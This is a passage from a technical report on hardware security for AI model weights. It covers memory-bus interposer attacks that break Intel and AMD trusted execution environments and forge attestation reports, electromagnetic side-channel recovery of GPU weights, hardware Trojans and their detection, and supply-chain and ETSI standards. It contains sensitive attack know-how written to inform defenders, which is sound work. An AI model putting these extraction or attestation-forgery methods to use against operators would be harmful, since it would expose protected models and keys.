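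An observer cannot decrypt 83, but can see that address 20 has returned to its earlier value. If the program always starts with a 0 there, the observer now knows that the third value is also 0. The encryption depends on the address, so equal values produce matching ciphertexts only at the same address, which is why the fourth write looks new.

An attacker who can alter traffic can also replay it. If they put 83 back after the second write, the CPU decrypts it to a valid 0. If a 1 at that address meant "this user is locked out", the replay removes the lockout.

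Preventing both attacks requires a counter that changes with every write, so that equal values encrypt differently, and a check that memory returns the latest version. Intel's older SGX, a TEE that protects a single program, had both on PC processors. There are too many counters to keep inside the CPU, so designers store them in ordinary memory and protect them with an integrity tree, in which each node authenticates the nodes below it and only the top stays on the chip.

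The tree adds a lot of overhead for large memories. In a simple design with 64-byte blocks and eight counters per node, it takes up about a seventh as much space as the data. It needs eight levels to protect 512 megabytes and twelve to protect a terabyte. A read may have to check every level not already in the CPU's cache. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) traces the weaker encryption to this problem of scale, noting that Intel dropped the older protections when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

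### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Researchers published three attacks on this design within a month in 2025. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and TEE.fail, and another from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September | 30 September | 28 October |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
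| What the device does | Records traffic | Redirects traffic | Records traffic |
| Cost | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Protection broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the attacker gets | SGX attestation key | Access to protected memory | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth Xeon generations and Xeon 6 as affected, while the AMD result was on Zen 5, the newest server generation the team tested. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) points out, but a dishonest operator already does.

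In TEE.fail, researchers recovered Intel's key by observing a single signature. Each signature of this type uses a fresh secret number, and anyone who learns that number can calculate the private key. To save time, the software splits the number into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table in memory. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the software filled the table. When the software later read an entry, they matched its ciphertext to their list, which revealed that piece of the secret number.

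The stolen key sits near the top of the machine's attestation chain. With it, the team could certify its own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report. The victim machine was fully patched and had Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate", so the forged reports also received that status.

AMD's newest processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops a hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory but does not stop a probe attached to the bus. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, even though its code takes the same time whatever the key, because this removes a timing leak but leaves the bus traffic readable.

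Battering RAM exploits replay and redirection. The interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach protected data through the unprotected address. An earlier attack by the same group, BadRAM, did this from startup, and Intel and AMD responded with a check at boot. The new interposer behaves normally until the check ends. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks, puts the cost of the hardware at about $50.

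### A genuine GPU report from another machine

None of these interposers can reach the high-bandwidth memory inside a GPU's package. The attacks still undermine confidential computing on GPUs, because the weights pass through the CPU first and the key service relies on the CPU's attestation report.

Chuang and colleagues tested this on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. They forged the CPU's attestation report and presented it with a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer. Verification succeeded, and a web front end for a language model ran with no TEE protection on either the CPU or the GPU. A key service that accepted both reports would release the key for decrypting the model's weights to a program whose memory the attacker can read.

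The weakness therefore extends to GPUs whose own attestation keys are still secret. Better protection inside the accelerator would not have prevented it.

### What the makers can and cannot repair

Intel (2025) responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by stating that its memory encryption has never protected integrity or prevented replay against someone with physical access. It assigned no vulnerability number and took the same position on TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise announced no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

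Software updates could not solve the problem because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption engine in current CPUs. Intel recommends an optional integrity mode, available from the fifth Xeon generation, to protect against redirection attacks such as Battering RAM, but this mode offers little protection against TEE.fail, which only reads data.

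Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers a robust hardware fix unrealistic for now and proposes proving who holds the machine instead. Ordinary attestation does not prove this. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that anyone can download the firmware Google publishes for its confidential virtual machines and run it at home. The resulting TDX report looks the same as one from Google's data centre.

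In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation reads the unique identifier of each CPU it owns and signs a certificate for it. A verifier checks the normal attestation report and then compares its identifier with the certificate. An attacker who has broken a machine of their own can forge its reports, but Intel's or AMD's certificate ties the stolen key to that machine's identifier, which the organisation never signed. Several schemes work along these lines:

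| Scheme | Who can vouch for a machine | Works with | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | Cloud providers registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Not clearly open to other owners |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner | SGX, TDX | Only Intel processors |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider | Machines with a TPM | Adds the TPM's own weaknesses, and 300–550 milliseconds per report |
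| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype; Arm tested only in emulation |

TEE Anchor adds about 5 milliseconds to each check, so the delay is not a significant drawback. Its weakness is that a certificate identifies only the server's owner. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who reach the organisation's own machines, so the organisation must keep them out and revoke the certificates of servers it sells.

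Proof of location would also not stop an attack that needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes a way to extract the root attestation seed from AMD's EPYC Milan processors with software alone. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then used a flaw in the circuit that controls access to the fuses. The chip derives its attestation key from the root seed and the firmware version, so an attacker with the seed could presumably calculate the key for a patched version and pass off an unpatched machine as updated.

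### How emissions reveal a weight

A chip draws a little more current when more of its bits change, and the current produces a magnetic field that a probe can pick up. The bits depend on the data, so the signal the probe picks up also depends on the data.

The attack follows the running sum inside a layer:

new sum = old sum + weight × input

An attacker who knows the old sum and the input can guess the weight, predict the signal for that guess, and see whether the prediction fits the measurements. Suppose the signal simply follows the number of 1s in the binary form of weight × input. The measurements below are invented, and the three middle columns count the 1s for three guesses:

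| Input | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |

Only the column for 3 rises and falls with the measurements. Real signals are noisy, so the attacker must correlate many thousands of measurements, called traces, with each column to find the best match. The attacker can then use the recovered weight to calculate the next sum and attack the next weight.

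Timing reveals less detail, because a multiplication on a GPU usually takes the same time whatever the numbers, but it helps identify a model's structure. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024) combined timing with electromagnetic traces to tell network architectures apart. An attacker needs this knowledge of the layers to attack the weights.

### Weights recovered from small GPUs

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) were the first to recover a neural network's weights from a GPU by physical measurement. They attacked the image-recognition network EfficientNet-B0 running on two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsink and placed a probe next to capacitors near the chip.

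| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |
| Most traces needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect traces | 10 days | 1 day |

The recovered values were exact, meaning that the correct candidate ranked first among all possible ones. On the Orin Nano, this took 300,000 traces for an average weight. Processing 16 images at once raised the number only to about 500,000.

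The team didn't have the computing resources to copy the whole network. Once the traces were ready, each weight took five or six minutes to calculate, so a million weights would take about ten years on one machine. An attacker could divide the work among many machines. Later layers of the 8-bit version are harder because each sum depends on four unknown weights, so there are about 4 billion combinations to test. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

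BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits that large models mostly use. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and the team modelled the combined signal of the whole group instead of treating all but one thread as noise. On a Jetson Orin Nano, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network. The paper gives the average number of traces needed as both 100,000 and 300,000. Combining three signals from the same trace reduced the number needed for one weight to about 10,000. The team chose the inputs so that only one weight at a time affected the result.

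The Kraken team also used an antenna to detect emissions from an RTX 4090, a large consumer graphics card, running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. The antenna picked them up from 100 centimetres away, through a pane of glass. In separate statistical tests, the far-field signal changed with the model's inputs and with a single weight. Recovering a weight's value is much harder than detecting such a change. The team estimated that each 16-bit weight could take up to 2^44 guesses, or about 18 trillion. The method also requires holding the rest of the sum constant, which may not be practical in a language model.

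### From a camera to a data centre

Extracting a trillion weights at BarraCUDA's rate would take more than 9 million years of machine time. Faster computers and better methods will reduce this, and Kraken has already cut the number of traces needed, but extraction at that scale is still far from practical.

Measurements are also harder to take on a large GPU. *BarraCUDA* predicts that an attacker would need to find every active processing block and might need several probes at once. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that even on small devices researchers have reported useful signals less than a thousandth as strong as the noise, and that a GPU mixes the activity of thousands of threads. In a data centre the model is also spread over several GPUs, each under a heatsink or cold plate that an attacker could not remove for ten days without someone noticing.

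Some attacks need to recover much less than a full set of model weights. Many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The Kraken paper points out that a thief already has the public weights and needs to recover only the additions. A 256-bit cryptographic key that unlocks the weights is smaller still, and is a far better target for a probe than the weights themselves. An attacker who can reach the server would do better to start with an interposer.

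The danger from emissions is therefore greatest for models inside products that customers or thieves can take home. For a leading model in a guarded building, emissions matter mainly because they could expose the keys in the root of trust.

### How laboratories test for leakage

Recovering a secret takes a long time, so laboratories usually run a quicker test that only asks whether the signal depends on the data. They record one group of traces with a fixed input and another with random inputs, and compare the two at each moment:

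t = (mean of fixed group − mean of random group) ÷ standard error

standard error = √(variance of fixed ÷ number of fixed traces + variance of random ÷ number of random traces)

By convention, a t-value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. If the groups did not really differ, chance would produce such a value about 7 times in a million.

The result depends heavily on how many traces the laboratory takes, so a pass means little unless the report gives that number. Suppose the two means differ by 0.02 and the variance in each group is 1. With 10,000 traces per group, the standard error is 0.014 and t is 1.4, so the chip passes. With 200,000, the standard error is 0.0032 and t is 6.3, so it fails.

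False alarms are also possible. A BarraCUDA trace of one layer had 400,000 samples, so about three would cross the threshold by chance even on a chip with no leak. The team confirmed its results by checking that the signal at the samples that crossed the threshold also correlated with the expected sums.

Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, applied the test to Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator with a fixed set of operations. Using 100,000 traces of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they measured peak t values of 155 in the first layer and 312 in the second. The chip clearly leaks, although they did not go on to recover weights.

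The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 17825, revised in 2024. It covers leakage of keys, passwords and similar secrets from cryptographic modules through timing, power and electromagnetic emission. Laboratories use it to check claims under ISO/IEC 19790, the general security standard for those modules. A laboratory could apply it to the root of trust inside an accelerator, but the circuits that multiply model weights are not a cryptographic module. A chip could therefore meet the standard and still leak a model in the way the Jetson modules do.

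### What it costs to reduce leakage

Masking splits each secret into random parts. To multiply an input by the weight 7, the chip picks a random number r, multiplies the input by r and by 7 − r, and adds the results at the end. Neither part reveals the weight by itself, and r changes every time. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications. Steps that are not simple sums, such as replacing negative values with zero, need special circuits to keep the parts separate. Kurian and colleagues conclude that existing TPUs cannot use masking for this reason. An attacker can also combine the signals from both parts, but this requires more traces.

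Noise and shielding are simpler, but the formula for t shows their limit. Making the noise ten times larger means an attacker needs a hundred times as many traces. That is a serious obstacle if the attack already took 20 million traces, but an attack that took 10,000 would then need one million, which is only a modest obstacle.

Kurian and colleagues designed a defence for chips already in use. They trained several versions of each layer that do the same job with different weights, and the model switches between them at random. Peak leakage fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer, but only from 155 to 152 in the first, because most of the first layer's leakage comes from the input. Protecting two layers of a larger image model raised the time per image from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds and lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points.

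A stronger setting brought the t-value below 4.5 for most of the second layer. That test used only 20,000 traces, and with 100,000 the same leakage would give a t-value more than twice as high.

Tamper detection addresses both bus devices and probes. Hardware security modules, the sealed units in which banks keep cryptographic keys, have sensors that erase the keys when someone opens the case. An AI server is harder to seal because technicians open it to replace failed memory and network cards, and each repair would erase the keys, which would then have to be reloaded.

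Defenders can use side channels too. Almusaddar and colleagues detected buffer overflows and Rowhammer attacks by comparing the performance counter readings from a GPU program with those from a trusted earlier run. The version of their method with hardware support slows programs by 4.6% on average but needs new circuits. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns these counters off, so operators of current GPUs have to choose between that mode and this kind of monitoring.

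### Whether physical attackers belong in the threat model

Intel and AMD designed these protections for servers in guarded buildings, and said so in their documents before 2025. The Ritual author, though critical of the industry, agrees that these buildings are well guarded. A Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, and installing an interposer on a live machine would take several people, any of whom might reveal the plan. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet service was one of TEE.fail's targets, similarly replied that the researchers had attacked a test copy in a laboratory, and that its production system already keeps operators away from the hardware.

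Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the operator, but the operator employs the guards who control physical access to the servers. Once someone has the server open, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes according to the Ritual author, or three according to Schneier. The $1,000 of equipment is a trivial expense next to a model that cost $100 million to train. RAND's higher security levels already require protection against physical attack.

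Much of the disagreement is about what the technology is for. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted by the Ritual author, rejects the aim of removing the host from the trust boundary altogether. She thinks the purpose is to make it "technically too expensive" to force a cloud company to hand over customer data. On that view, a physical attack that takes planning and leaves witnesses is an acceptable remaining risk.

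Relying on guards to prevent physical attacks is reasonable for a developer who rents from a large cloud company and trusts the institution but not every administrator. The TEE stops administrators who work remotely, and the guards stop people from tampering with the hardware. This is a poor argument when the model runs on a customer's premises or on a network that anyone can join, because the likely attacker controls access to the machine. The WireTap team at Georgia Tech and Purdue joined one such network's test system with a forged attestation report and received its master secret. They recommended that these networks stop admitting machines based on attestation alone.

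For valuable weights, it is safer to assume that anyone with physical possession of a current server can eventually read what its CPU protects. Developers can then limit which sites receive the decryption key, require proof of who owns each machine, and keep their best models out of sites they have no reason to trust.

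## How chips are kept trustworthy through design, manufacture and delivery

The protections covered so far work only if the chip's design is sound and the finished chip matches that design. Many companies work on an accelerator before a data centre receives it, and any of them can introduce a mistake or a deliberate change.

### From design block to resale

Accelerator designers usually license ready-made circuits, called design blocks, for parts such as the PCIe interface, and add their own. They describe the combined design in code. Software converts the code into a netlist, which lists the logic gates and the wires between them, and then into a layout, which gives the exact shapes in each layer of the chip. A foundry makes the chip from the layout. Other companies may package the chip with its memory, test it, load its keys and build it into a server, which the first owner may later resell.

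*Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel engineer Matthew Areno knew of no industry standard for describing these stages, so he made his own model with seven. Intel's teams had analysed threats in such different ways that exchanging information was slow.

The problems that have turned up in real products and factories differ from those that researchers have only demonstrated:

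| Stage | What can go wrong | Found in products or factories | Shown in studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and licensed blocks | A flaw or a Trojan | Boot ROM flaw in NVIDIA's Tegra, 2018 | Missing access checks in an open accelerator design |
| Design software | A tool adds or changes logic | No confirmed public case | Trojans inserted through design tools |
| Fabrication | An altered layout, or infected machines | Malware at the foundry TSMC, 2018 | Trojans added to finished layouts |
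| Packaging and testing | A debug port stays open | Hidden debug access in the ProASIC3 chip, 2012 | – |
| Loading keys | A key leaks | Leaked test key on hundreds of computer models, 2024 | – |
| Server assembly | A counterfeit or added part | No confirmed case of an added spy chip | – |
| Resale | Worn or fake parts sold as new | Counterfeit Cisco equipment, 2024 court case | – |

The TSMC outbreak began when staff connected a new machine to the factory network without noticing that it carried a virus. The outbreak interrupted production for about three days, but there was no sign that the virus changed any chip.

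Makers have to close a chip's debug ports after testing. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported finding an undocumented debug function in the ProASIC3, a programmable chip with military uses. They extracted the key that unlocked it by measuring the chip's power use. The manufacturer denied having designed a way around its customers' security.

Resale has produced some of the clearest criminal cases. In 2024 a US court sentenced a Florida man to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. Much of it was older or cheaper hardware that counterfeiters had altered to look new, and some reached military systems. ETSI notes that a large proportion of counterfeit chips are recycled. An accelerator's identity key exposes a copy but not a worn genuine chip, which laboratories can often recognise because signals take longer to pass through aged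 circuits.

Evidence for deliberate Trojans comes mainly from research. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. However, researchers have shown that inserting Trojans is feasible. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden 7-nanometre layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

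### Why ordinary testing misses a Trojan

A hardware Trojan usually has two parts. The trigger waits for a particular condition, and the payload then does the damage. Suppose that a trigger compares the data on a 64-bit connection with one stored value. A random test has one chance in 2^64 of supplying that value, so for n random tests:

chance of firing = 1 − (1 − 1/2^64)^n ≈ n ÷ 2^64

The approximation holds as long as n is far below 2^64, which is about 18 billion billion.

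| Random tests | Chance that the trigger fires |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 in 18 billion |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 18 million |
| 1 billion a second for a year | 1 in 585 |

The attacker knows the value that triggers the Trojan and needs to send it only once, perhaps inside ordinary input data. Engineers write tests for functions in the specification, which doesn't mention the Trojan.

Shorter triggers are much easier to catch. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a standard example that fires when one particular byte follows another. There are 65,536 possible two-byte sequences, so a million random tests would almost certainly set it off. An attacker who extends the sequence to eight bytes brings the number of possibilities back to 2^64.

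The payload in that example resets the chip. Other payloads leak an encryption key or overwrite two bits of an address. Two examples, taken from industrial designs, replace a circuit's arithmetic with a slightly different formula in certain modes. In an accelerator, such a payload could change a model's answers without altering its weights.

### Comparing a chip with a trusted one

Testers can look for a Trojan without triggering it by comparing the chip's power use, signal delays or temperature with those of a chip known to be clean, called a golden chip.

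Golden chips, which are known to be free of Trojans, are hard to get. If someone altered the layout before production, every chip made from it has the Trojan. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is clean by removing its layers and photographing them, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out that this destroys the chip. The laboratory would have to measure a few chips before taking them apart and, if they are clean, compare the rest with those measurements.

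A dormant Trojan also changes the measurements very little. In one test design with 9.87 million circuit elements, the Trojans account for 171, or 0.0017%. If two clean chips differ in power use by 1% because of normal manufacturing variation, that difference is nearly 600 times the Trojans' share of the circuit. Repeating the measurement reduces random noise but not the variation between chips.

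ETSI lists several machine-learning methods for this comparison and describes one as highly accurate, but gives no error rates. It also warns that a factory's process changes over time, so a method trained on predictions from before production can become less accurate. Some designers build sensors into the chip to detect changes, but a malicious foundry could alter the sensors too.

### Searching the circuit description

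Other methods examine the design before it goes to the foundry, so they need no golden chip. A 2025 contest organised by the design-software company Cadence gave entrants 60 netlists, of which 40 contained one of ten known types of Trojan and 20 were clean.

Entrants also had to identify the Trojan's gates. The contest graded this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged gates that belong to the Trojan) with recall (the share of the Trojan's gates that are flagged) and has a maximum of 1. The top five teams averaged 0.886, but they identified only 70% of the clean designs as Trojan-free.

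Nader Tehrani and colleagues later did better with a set of hand-written rules, about one for each type of Trojan. Their program detected all 40 Trojans, scored 0.957 on the gates and cleared 19 of the 20 clean designs. A language model they trained for comparison found 83% of the Trojan gates, but only 20% of the gates it flagged were part of a Trojan.

The false alarms matter more than they seem to. If one design in 1,000 has a Trojan, a method that catches every Trojan but also flags 5% of clean designs will raise about 50 false alarms for each real Trojan. If it flags 30% of clean designs, it will raise about 300.

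The rules also depend on knowing the Trojan in advance, so a new type might escape detection. Several of them assume that wires in the same group share a name, so an attacker might also escape detection by naming the wires differently.

*TrojanLoC* (2025) applies a language model to the original design code instead of the netlist. It reached F1 scores of 0.99 for identifying the affected modules and 0.92 for the affected lines of code. This check comes before the design software runs, so it cannot find anything the software adds.

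Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, tried to find Trojans without examples to learn from. Their method rewrites the netlist using a single kind of gate, learns which connections are common in the design, and ranks the gates by how unusual their connections are. An engineer then inspects the highest-ranked gates.

On average, the top 10% of gates included 60% of the Trojan gates, but the share was 100% in one circuit and 10% in another, where choosing gates at random would be expected to do as well. On the design with 9.87 million elements, the top 10% contained 154 of the 171 Trojan elements. The engineer would still have to look at nearly a million elements, of which about one in 6,400 belonged to a Trojan.

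Real chips would probably cause more confusion than the public benchmark designs in the study, which contained no test circuits, because test circuits and power-saving circuits also have unusual connections. Popryho and colleagues recommend removing such circuits before the analysis, but the search would then miss any Trojan hidden among them.

### Photographing the chip

Finding out what a foundry changed requires examining the finished chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues ground and etched away the silicon from the back of four chips and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Software then compared each cell, a small standard circuit such as a logic gate, with the design file.

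One team made ten cells on each of four chips differ from the design file, and a second team imaged the chips and found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for an analyst to check by eye. Dust or debris caused 161 of the false alarms.

Scale is a bigger obstacle for an accelerator. The images of the 28-nanometre chip took about 36 hours and covered just under one square millimetre. At that rate, imaging NVIDIA's H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, would take one microscope about three and a half years. The H100's features are also much smaller, so the images would need more detail. Imaging only the root of trust, which takes up a small part of the chip, would be far more practical.

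Imaging also covers only the chips that the laboratory destroys. If a foundry added a Trojan to 1% of its chips and a buyer photographed five at random, all five would be clean 95% of the time.

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images to ask whether better microscopes would solve the problem. They developed a comparison method that found all 40 changes, including the three the first team had missed. They also found pairs of cells that look the same in these images but do opposite things, such as passing a signal on unchanged and reversing it. The 28-nanometre cell library had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one each, and the 65-nanometre library had pairs that were nearly identical.

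These pairs are enough for a serious attack. In the layout of a small open-source processor, the team swapped two cells for their twins. The circuit that controls programs' access to protected functions then always granted access. The team designed this chip but did not manufacture it. The Trojan has no trigger, so a test that tried a forbidden operation would expose it.

Designers can prevent the swap by not using the nine cell types involved. On the 28-nanometre design, this increased area by 0.013% and power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in newer processes, although they tested none as advanced as those used for current accelerators. They also recommend protecting the layout file on its way to the foundry, because one person with access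 to the file could make the swap.

### What AI-assisted checks found in an accelerator

Many security problems begin when designers accidentally leave something out. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to look for such problems in the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, an open-source design. They examined the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the rest of the accelerator.

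The agents listed what the module needed to protect, described a possible attacker, planned tests and wrote the test code. A conventional simulator then ran 31 requests. The module forwarded 30 of them (29 writes and one read) without checking whether the sender had permission. It also accepted the remaining request, for an address that no part of the accelerator uses.

The format of the requests explains the result. Each has 50 bits: 32 for data, 16 for the address, one to mark a write and one to say whether the sender expects a reply. No bits identify the sender or its privileges, so the module cannot check either. Some of the requests went to parts that move data in and out of memory. An attacker who controlled those parts might be able to expose or redirect a model's weights.

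Hasan and colleagues do not claim that products using the design are vulnerable. Their simulation did not include the surrounding chip, where a designer can block unauthorised requests before they reach the module. They suggest either blocking requests this way or adding the sender's identity to each request and having the module check it.

The study is good evidence that AI can take a security check from a list of assets to a working test. It provides little evidence of how reliably AI does this, because it covers one module and does not report how many problems the agents missed or wrongly flagged. The simulator was important because it showed what the module actually did, regardless of what the agents had predicted.

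### Catalogues and standards

MITRE's *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025) gives designers a shorter list of mistakes to look for than the full catalogue, with 11 entries and five more that experts added. SecurityWeek (2025) reports that five of the 11 were also on the first list, from 2021, and describes the failure to clear sensitive information before reuse as the top entry. LeftoverLocals was a flaw of this kind. However, MITRE's page lists the entries by catalogue number, so the first may not be the most important. Two of the 11 entries and two of the experts' additions concern debugging functions. All the entries describe design weaknesses rather than Trojans.

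A company that buys a design block also needs to know what inside it needs protection. Accellera, an industry body that writes chip-design standards, has a format for this called Security Annotation for Electronic Design Integration (SA-EDI). A seller could use it to declare, for instance, that outsiders must not change a certain register. An IEEE project, P3164, deals with how to identify what needs protection. Hasan and colleagues report that both provide a useful vocabulary but leave engineers with much of the work.

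SEMI, the trade association for chip manufacturing, writes cybersecurity standards for chip factories. E187 sets twelve requirements for production equipment, and E169 gives guidance on securing the equipment's information systems. Equipment can become less secure after delivery, when a technician opens a port or installs software, so E191 defines how computers on the factory network report their security status.

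SEMI also publishes a free questionnaire that lets a supplier answer its customers' security questions once, in a common form. Suppliers must support their answers with evidence. EMSNow's *Addressing Cybersecurity Across the Semiconductor Manufacturing Supply Chain* describes a project by Swansea University and SEMI to work out what that evidence should be, with workshops in March 2026.

SEMI published T26, a specification for tracing parts, in September 2025. It specifies a distributed ledger, a record that many companies share so that none of them can secretly rewrite it. The ledger describes a chip's history, but a thief could still swap the chip for another. The buyer needs a way to match the chip to its entry, such as its identity key.

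NIST's *Hardware Security* page lists mostly planned work, including a secure development framework for semiconductors and a public set of flawed and corrected designs for testing detection tools. NIST also plans to measure how well techniques such as splitting production between foundries hinder Trojans, because some of these techniques have no agreed measure of effectiveness. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) proposes a way to score threats in which attackers at different stages work together.

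One finished NIST guide, SP 1800-34, helps buyers check a delivered computer. The vendor stores a record of the computer's parts on the computer, and the buyer uses software to compare that record with the parts actually present.

| Work | What it can show about a finished chip | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's list | Which known weaknesses the designers looked for, if they kept records | That they found them all, or that nobody added a Trojan |
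| SA-EDI and P3164 | What the block's designer thought needed protection | That the protection works in the finished chip |
| SEMI E187 and E191 | That the factory's machines met security requirements or reported a secure state | That the layout was clean when it reached the factory |
| SEMI T26 | Where the chip has been, according to the companies that handled it | That their entries are true, or what the circuit does |
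| NIST SP 1800-34 | That a computer's parts match the vendor's record | That the parts were sound when the vendor recorded them |
| NIST's planned measures and test designs | How well a detection tool or protective technique performs | That a particular chip is free of flaws or Trojans |

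## What ETSI's AI security standards require of hardware

ETSI's AI security texts cover the whole machine, while most of the standards discussed so far deal with a single mechanism, such as attestation messages or memory refresh. The texts began with a survey in 2022 and led to a set of requirements in May 2026, but many of the strongest hardware protections in the final text are only recommendations.

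### From a survey to a specification

When ETSI published its survey, GR SAI 006, in March 2022, it knew of no trusted execution environment (TEE) for specialised AI chips and called the subject a "grey area". It expected adding one to be technically straightforward, because designers would not have to support older products. NVIDIA shipped the H100's confidential mode 16 months after the survey.

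Until then, researchers had to make do with the TEEs in ordinary CPUs. The survey describes Slalom, a 2019 system from Stanford University that runs a model in a CPU's TEE but sends the heavy matrix multiplications to an untrusted GPU. The TEE checks the results with Freivalds's algorithm. Suppose the GPU returns C as the product of A and B. The TEE picks a random vector r and tests whether:

A × (B × r) = C × r

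Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes far less work than multiplying two matrices. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications by the usual method, while the check takes about 50 million. When the vector r consists of random 0s and 1s, a wrong product C passes at most half the time, so 20 checks reduce the chance to less than one in a million. The check could also expose a flipped bit in the GPU's copy of the weights if the TEE has a clean copy, but the GPU still processes the weights unencrypted.

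GR SAI 009 followed in February 2023. It lists 16 threats to the platform itself and 21 to the models and data on it, and proposes a framework of protections. An industry group wrote both reports, which represent only the views of the members who took part. A formal technical committee then developed the framework into TS 104 033, the 2026 specification. According to ETSI's *TC SAI*, the committee's remit includes responding to EU policy requests on securing AI.

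Several provisions became stronger. Secure boot and tenant isolation went from "should" to "shall", and decryption tied to a particular accelerator went from "may" to "should". Protection for the CPU-accelerator connection appeared for the first time.

The 2026 specification gives remote attestation less weight than the 2023 framework, which recommended that platforms support it, together with measurements stored in a chip such as a TPM. The specification's main clauses mention it only in an example of how to provide secure boot, which imposes no obligation. A platform can therefore conform without being able to prove what software it loaded. The 2023 framework also recommended separating the management network from the network that carries the service's own data. The specification has no equivalent, despite the attacks on baseboard management controllers (BMCs) in the years between.

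### Three layers and thirteen hardware components

ETSI's specification divides an AI computing platform into three layers. The hardware layer contains the processors, accelerators, storage and network equipment. The basic software layer contains the operating system, the chip makers' development kits and the software for virtual machines and containers. The application enabling layer contains deep learning frameworks and management tools. The specification is for data centres and for edge computing, in which companies run models on machines close to users or sensors, but makers of phones and embedded devices can adapt it.

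Annex B describes 13 hardware components. Ten of them form five pairs, each with one component on the host (the CPU side of the server) and one on the accelerator.

| Component | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Host and accelerator | Stores measurements of firmware and software and reports them |
| Trusted boot module | Host and accelerator | Holds the first boot code, protected against tampering |
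| Hardware unique key | Host and accelerator | Generates or encrypts other keys, using a secret set at the factory |
| Hardware-mediated execution environment | Host and accelerator | Runs sensitive functions apart from the operating system |
| Secure communication module | Host and accelerator | Encrypts or isolates the traffic between the two |
| Resource isolation module | Accelerator | Divides processing units and memory among users and enforces quotas |
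| Abnormality detection module | Whole platform | Watches the CPU, memory, accelerators and network cards for errors |
| Minimal system | Whole platform | Restores the platform after an attack or failure |

The pairs matter because a report from the host's root of trust may contain nothing about the accelerator. Under the 2023 framework, the host and the accelerator each perform a measured boot and record the results in their own root of trust.

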